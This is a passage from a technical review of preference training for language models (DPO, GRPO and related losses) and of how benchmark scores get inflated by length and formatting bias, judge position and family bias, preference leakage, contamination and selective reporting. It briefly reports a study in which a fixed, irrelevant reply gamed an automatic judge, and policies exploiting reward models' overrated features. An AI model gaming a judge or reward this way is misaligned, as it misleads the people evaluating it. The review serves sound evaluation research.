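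The comparison should also control for the number of responses. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports that losses using a group of responses beat DPO trained on a single pair, even when that pair is the best and worst responses, and that most of these losses gave better results as groups grew from two responses to eight. It also shows that training on all pairs in a group has the same average gradient as training on one random pair from it, but with less noise. Training on pairs from more prompts could also reduce the noise, so an equal-budget test should include a pairwise model trained on the same total number of responses, spread over more prompts.

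Such a test would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs. Testing four losses with 24 settings each would take 96 runs, or roughly 2,300 to 4,600 GPU-hours, and longer lists would add to this. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. Continuing only the six top-ranked settings for each loss past that point would cut the compute by about half.

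## Pairs and groups of answers in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far trained on lists of responses collected and ranked beforehand. Such lists go out of date as the policy changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so training compares answers that the current policy gives. This is slower, because generating the responses takes much of the training time. The two settings also overlap, since *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a group-relative update without assuming that the responses come from the current policy.

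For some tasks, a program can set the reward by checking the response. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. Summaries and chat replies can't be checked this way, so developers rely on a reward model's estimate of their quality. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, works with either kind of reward. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, larger groups don't rank them any more finely, but they seem to help because they more often contain both kinds and make the updates less noisy.

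### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For each response in the group, GRPO calculates an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy, and the standard version adds a KL penalty.

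Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first response is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The update for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is the same as pairing each right answer with each wrong one and raising the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one in all four pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this form for any mix of right and wrong answers. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that GRPO's gradient, before the division by the standard deviation, is an average over all pairs in the group,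 with each pair weighted by the difference between its rewards. This makes GRPO a sum over pairs, like all-pairs DPO.

With a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.51 and 0.50, so only the order of the responses matters, as in DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO push the same kind of pairs apart and differ only in how they weight each pair.

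DPO and GRPO still differ in how they weight pairs. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises relative to the other's, while GRPO's advantages don't depend on implicit rewards. Unlike DPO's, GRPO's weight for a pair also depends on the rest of the group. In an example from *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages that differ by 2.0 when they are the only responses in the group. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that difference to about 0.9.

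### Two answers against sixteen

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and that two responses are enough to do this. They trained three models with groups of 2 and 16 responses, using 7,500 questions from either the MATH or the DAPO-Math dataset. The table gives accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each question.

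| Model and training data | Untrained (%) | Groups of 2 (%) | Groups of 16 (%) | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
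| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. But the 98.1% includes the accuracy the models had before training. In their table, groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, and 85% for the DeepSeek model, which is still a good result given the time saved.

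The biggest loss from using groups of two was on hard questions. The DeepSeek model solved 56.4% of the AIME 2025 competition problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of 16, compared with 46.8% after training with groups of two. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. On another benchmark, the 7B model did better by this measure with groups of two.

The runs differed in more than group size. Each batch had 512 responses, from 256 prompts with groups of two and from 32 prompts with groups of 16. The learning rate was eight times higher for groups of two. The experiment also doesn't show how accurate the models trained with groups of 16 were after a fifth of the time. In a separate test with four group sizes, the training reward rose with the total number of responses, so some of the saving may come from stopping when further training adds little.

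Wu and colleagues answer the worry about hard questions by pointing out that small groups are as likely as large ones to find a right answer if the total number of responses is the same. But the totals differed in their main experiment, where each question got 20 responses with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16 over ten passes through the data. If the policy solves a question 2% of the time and doesn't improve, it has a 33% chance of finding at least one right answer in 20 attempts and a 96% chance in 160.

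Other experiments suggest that groups of two answers are slightly too small and that gains level off at around eight. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO on five benchmarks that combine images and text. Average accuracy was 56.6% with groups of two, 57.8% with four and 59.3% with eight, and it stayed at about 59% for groups of up to 32. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), final scores on a coding benchmark were between 15.3% and 15.6% for groups of 8, 12 and 16. *R³L* (2026) also reports diminishing returns and calls eight a practical choice.

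The best group size depends on the task. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool, *Search-E1* (2026) reports that cutting the group from five responses to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while increasing it to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and used 46% more compute. In *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to abstain from questions they can't answer, going from 4 to 32 responses raised precision by 5 to 11 points on three datasets. However, that method also uses the group to estimate the reward for abstaining, so ordinary GRPO may not need such large groups.

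### Where the benefit of larger groups comes from

A group is useful only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group of size G is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of solving the question | Group of 2 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

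For very hard questions, the total number of attempts is what matters. When the policy solves a question 1% of the time, eight groups of two also have about a 15% chance of including a mixed group. For moderately difficult questions, small groups waste more of the policy's answers, since at a 50% success rate half of the pairs contain two right or two wrong answers.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes GRPO's improvement with group size mainly to having fewer wasted groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control that held the number of attempts per update fixed, supports this. Its method also learns from wasted groups, and its advantage over ordinary training was largest with groups of 8 and had almost disappeared with groups of 32, where wasted groups are rare. Wu and colleagues instead replaced each wasted pair with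 new responses, and groups of two then overtook groups of 16 on MATH in less time. Another approach, in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), is to give hard questions more attempts than easy ones.

Larger groups also reduce noise, because they give a better estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt. But like longer lists, they leave room for fewer prompts when the number of responses per update, N, is fixed. Zhou and colleagues show that the error in the gradient then depends on group size G as

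c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(NG)

The first term comes from differences between prompts and increases with group size, while the last comes from estimating the average reward and shrinks as the group grows. The best group size is √(c₃/c₁), which does not depend on N. Halving or doubling this size raises the sum of these two terms by only 25%.

Their experiments fit a flat curve of performance against group size. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with 1,024 responses per update, repeating each setting five times. Groups of 32 did best at most checkpoints, but most differences between sizes from 4 to 128 were not statistically significant. On MATH, with a 7B model and one run per setting, the best size was 64 or 128, depending on the budget. With 4,096 responses per update, groups of 4 scored 76.9% and groups of 128 scored 77.6%. These tests did not include groups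 of two, where the last term of the formula is largest.

Group size also changes how much weight each question gets. Averaged over many samples, the update for a question that the policy solves with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p) with groups of two, and to the square root of p(1 − p) with very large groups. A question solved 10% of the time gets 36% of the weight of one solved half the time in groups of two, and 60% in very large groups. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, so a developer could get a similar effect to large groups by using groups of two and reweighting the questions.

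### Plackett-Luce updates for sampled groups

Ranking information can help only if the reward distinguishes more than right from wrong. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) introduce POLPO, which ranks responses to tasks with several checks, such as writing programs that must pass several tests. One response ranks above another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a test that the other fails, POLPO leaves them unordered.

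POLPO samples eight responses per prompt, uses their implicit rewards in the Plackett-Luce model, and adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings that fit the known comparisons. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Suppose y₁ passes tests 1 and 2, y₂ passes only test 3, and y₃ passes only test 1. The only known comparison ranks y₁ above y₃, and three of the six possible rankings fit it. Their probabilities add up to σ(s₁ − s₃), so the loss is the DPO loss for that pair and y₂ has no effect. With two responses, the method is therefore DPO on freshly sampled pairs, but with more comparisons its loss generally differs from a sum of DPO losses.

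The main evaluation used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The table shows the share of problems where the model's program passed all three tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, reward for passing all tests | 41.5 | 66.5 |
| GRPO, reward for share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 |
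| DPO on all known pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 |
| POLPO, all tests passed or not | 39.9 | 66.4 |
| POLPO, order by share of tests passed | 42.0 | 67.4 |
| POLPO, test-by-test comparisons | 44.7 | 67.9 |

With test-by-test comparisons, POLPO beats the better version of GRPO by 2.3 points on the small model and by 1.3 points, or about seven of the 500 problems, on the larger one. With only a pass-or-fail order, it does no better than GRPO. This makes sense because, when the implicit rewards are all equal, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes all right answers up equally and all wrong ones down equally, as GRPO does.

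A smaller experiment shows that a policy rewarded for the share of tests it passes can fail to learn the whole task. The policy had to assemble a variant of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise, which was tested on 60 inputs. In the hardest version, GRPO with this reward passed 98% of the tests on average but almost never passed the one for input 33, which needs two rules at once. POLPO learned to solve the whole task about 90% of the time after roughly 100,000 programs. GRPO managed this in only one of five runs, even with 512,000 programs.

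It is less clear whether the listwise loss is needed. On MBPP, DPO trained on the same comparisons did much worse than POLPO. On IFM5, a test of following up to five instructions at once, DPO satisfied every instruction in 61.0% of cases and POLPO in 61.3%, while the better version of GRPO reached 57.1%. Nearly all of POLPO's gain over GRPO on IFM5 therefore came from the comparisons, which DPO's pairwise loss could also use.

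de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, also obtain DPO from a Plackett-Luce model of two sampled responses. They derive GRPO from a model that picks a single best response, after an approximation. Their experiments with language models don't test a Plackett-Luce loss, however. They train on the best few responses from small random batches of past attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this answered 35.5% of questions correctly on a search task, compared with a published 33.6% for GRPO, which they describe as a match within noise. *Listwise Policy Optimization* takes yet another route, using the rewards to set a target probability for each sampled response and fitting the policy to those targets.

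### When the reward is a model's opinion

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so nearly every group produces an update, even if all its answers are bad. Larger groups are therefore not needed to find a contrast, though they still reduce noise and provide a longer ranking. They may also give the policy more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Wu and colleagues tested only checkable rewards, so new experiments are needed to show whether their case for groups of two holds with reward models.

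Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, which makes the order of their scores more trustworthy than the distances between them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values based on rank, from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. For scores of 5.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, GRPO gives advantages of +1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.64, while GOPO gives +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. GOPO limits the influence of one extreme score but also turns tiny differences among the other three into large ones.

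Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation or chat, using groups of eight answers. GOPO reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts earlier in training, after 100 steps for the 8B model on summaries. A judge preferred the summaries from this 100-step model to those from the final GRPO model 52% of the time. The use of ranks may not fully explain the faster progress. With groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically about 30% larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues note that the larger updates move the policy away from its starting point faster. Testing GOPO with its advantages scaled down to GRPO's size would separate the effect of ranks from that of larger updates.

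## How benchmark scores rise without better answers

When a model's judgements supply the reward or the score, anything that influences those judgements can raise the score, including features that don't make an answer more useful. This is usually unintentional. Labellers may prefer long answers, the labelling model and the judge may favour the same kinds of answer, or a researcher may keep the best of several runs.

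### Why preference training lengthens answers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The preferred responses in the data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still when β was lower.

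The implicit reward helps explain how a small difference in length became so large. It correlated little with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained models wrote. The dataset has few answers as long as those, so nothing in training corrects the policy when it extrapolates from "slightly longer is better".

Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss itself also contributes to length bias. A response's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 and β is 0.1, the reward rises by 0.2 for a 200-token response and by 0.4 for a 400-token one, so the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses is easier to widen with long responses.

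The effect is smaller in newer measurements but still clear. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that the 227 people who labelled the MultiPref dataset chose the longer response about 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 33% and those of Llama 3.1 8B by 22%. Labels from a model can also lengthen answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on preferences labelled by GPT-4o produced answers to AlpacaEval's prompts that were about 200 characters longer than those produced by DPO on pairs that treated the larger model's response as better.

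One remedy is to change the loss. Park and colleagues add a length term to DPO:

−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens and the researcher sets α. Ferrara and colleagues instead add θ(δ_w − δ_l), where δ is 1 for a long response and 0 otherwise, and training learns θ from the labels. On the small model θ started at zero and settled near 0.8. At that value, if the two responses' implicit rewards are equal, a pair in which the short response won gets 2.2 times the weight of a pair in which the long one won, because the labellers' taste for length already explains part of the second result.

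The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The "length gap" is how much more accurately the implicit reward predicts people's choices when the two responses differ in length than when they don't.

| Training | Answer length (tokens) | Length gap (points) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 310 | not applicable | 4.85 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | 317 | −3.8 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all labellers | 344 | 3.4 | 6.10 |
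| DPO | 378 | 9.5 | 6.52 |
| SamPO, Lu and colleagues' method | 383 | 6.1 | 6.70 |

Ranking the methods by reward model score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by answer length, so DPO's lead over BA-DPO is little evidence of better quality. The fixed penalty removed most of the added length but overcorrected, leaving a policy that favours short responses, while SamPO did not shorten the answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports more success with such a correction, with better results from outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

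Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can't determine from the labels how much of the added length is bias, so this remains a matter of judgement. If everyone prefers long answers, the data look the same whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them.

Some reward models lean towards concise answers instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer 8-billion-parameter model picked it 71% of the time when it was verbose and 85% when it was concise.

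Training can also raise the win rate early by making answers longer, and then stall. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising and ended higher, and answers were about half as long.

### Formatting and confident tone

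MultiPref's annotators favoured formatting about as strongly as length, choosing a response with Markdown over one without it about 73% of the time. Yet DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. The rate rose from 58% to 62% for the small model and from 56% to 57% for the larger one, within the variation between runs. The implicit reward had still learned the preference, since it predicted annotators' choices about seven points better on pairs that differed in formatting.

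Correcting for one bias can push training towards another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as a general pattern. When Ferrara and colleagues used the length penalty at its published strength, the small model's answers shortened sharply to 138 tokens and its Markdown rate rose to 70%. A gain that remains after length control could therefore still come from headings and lists.

The evidence on confident tone is weaker. Park and colleagues note that users often rate eloquent, well-formatted answers highly even when they are less helpful. But tone is harder to measure than length, and none of these experiments isolates its effect. A direct test would have a judge compare two versions of the same answer, one with hedges and one without, for both correct and incorrect answers.

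### Judges that favour the first answer or their own family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to compare one another's answers to 194 prompts. Every judge saw each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner 55% of the time, more than the 50% expected if the judges had chosen at random. The rate was 42% for Qwen and 79% for Gemma.

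AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers, so on average no model benefits from being first. But this makes verdicts that depend only on position random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. If 40% of verdicts are of this kind, a model that should win 20% of its comparisons wins 32%, and a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to six. Judging both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties exposes the problem, but it requires twice as many judgements and the ties still hide real differences.

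Family bias is harder to measure, because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Each family's judge favoured that family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 6.7 points on average (3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma). The effect remained after controlling for length and human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it, since judges gave their own family's text about twice the probability per token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

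In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong self-preference among its three judges, except in Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the least stable judge.

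Family bias is less of a problem for comparing two losses than these figures suggest. The two trained models usually start from the same model, so the judge's bias for or against that model's family should raise or lower both scores by similar amounts. The bias can still distort a comparison with a baseline from another family.

### When the labeller and the judge are related

A judge can also favour a model because that model was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then both judged the two copies against each other.

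The leakage score is the percentage by which a student model's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If the two judges are equally biased, a score of 18.4% means that each prefers its own student in 59% of comparisons.

| Training and judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, judge wrote the data | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| SFT, judge from the same series | 10.1 | 7.6 |
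| SFT, older judge from the same family | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| DPO, judge labelled the data | 7.7 | 2.7 |

DPO had much less leakage than SFT, probably because the labelling models only chose between two responses to each prompt, so the student didn't copy their wording. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was almost zero even after SFT. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student wrote an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between the GPT and Gemini models. Both results suggest that the judges respond to familiar style.

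UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2 are related in this way, since GPT-4 labelled the first and GPT-4 Turbo judges the second. Going by the table, the labels alone probably add only a point or two to the win rate of a model trained with DPO. But GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) drew four of these models at random for each prompt, so about a quarter of the prompts should have a GPT-4 response, and it was probably often the preferred one. Training on the original responses therefore also teaches some of GPT-4's style.

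Leakage inflates the difference between two losses only if one of them follows the labeller's preferences more closely than the other. InfoNCA might, since it trains on GPT-4's scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, InfoNCA did slightly better relative to DPO under automatic judges than under human raters, but the gap is too small to prove leakage.

LiPO used its labelling model as one of its two scorers. The RCPO and f-RPO experiments separated ranking from judging better, using a Skywork reward model to rank the answers and GPT models to judge the results. Even a separate reward model may not be independent of the judge, because developers can train it on GPT-4's labels, as Cui and colleagues did with theirs.

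### Prompts that appear in both training and test data

Many of AlpacaEval's prompts also appear in public training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly documented models, reports that 46.5% of the prompts overlap with LMSYS Chat and 19.2% with ShareGPT, both collections of chatbot conversations, and 18.3% with OpenAssistant 2. The overlap with OpenAssistant 2 is unsurprising, because AlpacaEval took 188 of its 805 prompts from Open Assistant.

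UltraFeedback contains 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, so it could have inherited some of this overlap. Before releasing it, Cui and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words shared with several test sets, including AlpacaEval, and removed 48 samples. UltraFeedback is also missing from the *Tulu 3* list of datasets that overlap with more than 5% of a test set, though that list isn't complete. Large-scale copying from AlpacaEval therefore seems unlikely, but a 13-word search can't find paraphrases or prompts shorter than 13 words. Cui and colleagues did include every question from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Lambert lists this among the known cases of contamination.

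Training data can overlap with a benchmark even if no one copied the test into it. About 5,000 training prompts in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) may overlap with RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. A Llama model generated those prompts, and RewardBench's developers suspect that the model had been trained on the benchmark's test prompts.

Models trained with different losses on the same prompts benefit about equally from any overlap with the benchmark, so overlap can't easily explain a difference between them. It is a bigger concern when a paper compares its model with one trained on other data. Training on prompts that are only similar to the benchmark's may be enough to raise a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of data and increased the share taken from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The win rate on Arena-Hard, whose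 prompts come from the same website, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while scores on other tasks improved little. Some of this gain may be real skill at answering such prompts, but that skill is narrower than the score suggests.

### The best of ten equally good runs

Researchers can raise a score just by choosing what to report after seeing the test results. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a new method and one version of the baseline, and all eleven models have a true win rate of 40%. With 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores averages 42.7%, so the new method appears to lead by 2.7 points. Because all eleven models are equally good, the new method has a 10 in 11 chance of getting the highest score.

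All the models answer the same prompts, which reduces this advantage. In the earlier paired comparison, the difference between two methods had a standard error of 1.3 points. With that much noise, the best of ten leads the baseline by an average of 1.4 points, still as large as many published gains. On a new set of prompts, the expected lead is zero.

The ten versions could be random seeds, settings or checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so choosing the best one usually raises the score less, but it can still favour one method over another. Park and colleagues' DPO run peaked early, and a team that reported only the best checkpoint would not show that further training brought no improvement.

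A team can also choose among judges and baselines. In the RCPO experiments, the best method's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard disappeared under the second judge. Tang and Feng reported both judges' results, but the method would have looked much stronger in a paper that gave only the first judge's.

Tuning every method equally removes most of the unfair advantage, but the scores remain too high unless the team tests its chosen model on new prompts.

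### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found the same kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies corresponds to an expected win rate of 52% for the higher-scoring copy, and the 38-point gap between the two versions corresponds to 55%.

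LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the problem in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap and that any developer may test several versions. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but these depend on how much they assumed the versions vary. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another.

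Sampling error alone would produce a figure between these. The identical copies' scores had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would at first score about 22 points too high. More votes would shrink that error, which is consistent with LMArena's lower estimate.

If the versions really differ, the one that voters like best will keep its lead. LMArena considers this a good use of the leaderboard and may be right, but the winning version could also lead because of the length or formatting of its answers. LMArena said that when a developer had tested more than ten versions, it would label scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for luck, but they wouldn't remove an advantage that came from style.

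### Defences and their limits

Length control works well against plain padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that it substantially shrinks leaderboard gains from verbosity, with human voters as well as model judges. But it can also penalise useful detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research suggesting that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The same research compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, which avoids estimating what would happen at equal length. Style control also corrects for features such as headings and lists, but only those that someone has thought to measure.

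Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's taste if their errors differ. When the judges' errors have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli whose title reports nine judges with two effective votes. They also found in their own experiment that adding a family connection between one judge and one candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

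Correcting a judge's verdicts afterwards can reduce its bias, but it requires human labels. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate calibration set cut this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. Neither changing the judge's instructions nor paraphrasing the answers helped.

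Keeping prompts secret prevents developers from training on the test, but testing a model that runs on its developer's servers sends every prompt to that developer. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to those models. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the prompts for errors or bias, so they have to trust the organisation that runs the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that even an open stream of new prompts can favour models that have adapted to the formats and topics popular with its users.

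None of these measures reliably stops deliberate cheating. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a fixed reply unrelated to the question reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A simple check for repeated answers would catch that, but not manipulation that varies from prompt to prompt. AlpacaEval's leaderboard listed verified results separately from community submissions. By October 2024, the best length-controlled win rate was 57.5% among verified results and 78.5% among community submissions. The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, but it is a good reason to regenerate the answers in a surprising submission using the model itself.

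Reading a sample of the answers is the easiest way to catch gross failures. If 5% of a model's answers have an obvious defect, someone who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Small gains are harder to detect this way, because a preference rate from 100 human comparisons has a standard error of about five points, and people often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

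## Whether the gains appear on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety

Tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's taste, so they provide a separate check on models that gain on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. Preference training on chat data usually changes scores on factual knowledge only slightly. Its effect on mathematics scores is less predictable. One model lost 21 points on school problems while its AlpacaEval score doubled, and another gained 21 points on AlpacaEval with no loss in mathematics. The learning rate, the training data and the starting model all affect the outcome.

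### What a judge rewards when it has five criteria

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of judges' scores with results on tests that have fixed answers. They first rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Most of the models it judged were versions of Llama 3 8B trained in different ways.

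Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges weight style more heavily than facts and safety. The correlations don't prove this, because each judge gave all its ratings in a single reply, and a good impression on one criterion can carry over to the others. Their analysis of 12,000 sets of ratings fits that explanation, since correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor. Safety ratings were nearly identical for most models, so they could hardly have affected the ranking.

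The team then altered the answers of its highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, making the wording repetitive by 8%, compressing the answers by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic by 96%. This is better evidence that the judge was lenient about errors, but the changes were not equally large. The factual edit left the rest of the answer intact, while the sarcasm ran through every sentence and went against the judge's instructions, which asked for a friendly tone. In the published example, the compressed answer also lost some useful detail, leaving out aggregation and filtering as ways to process the data.

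### Facts, instructions and safety in SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions. About 22,550 of them test "world knowledge", a category that includes reasoning, mathematics and coding. Another 740 test instruction-following, mostly with IFEval, in which a program checks whether responses meet requirements such as a word limit. The remaining 129,090 cover safety, including social bias, toxic language and harmful requests.

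The published margins of error match those for pooled questions, so larger tests seem to count for more. If so, one test of social bias, BBQ, makes up 45% of the safety score. The paper also treats world knowledge as a measure of honesty, which is questionable because a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give a misleading answer, or lack it and acknowledge that.

The table shows three Llama 3 8B models, each with different SFT data, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

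| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores more than doubled for two of the three models, while world knowledge scores fell by one to two points for all three. Those losses are probably real, because each knowledge score has a margin of error of about half a point. The changes in instruction-following are all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer. The UltraChat figures are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different values. It lists an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 after it, which would mean that safety fell.

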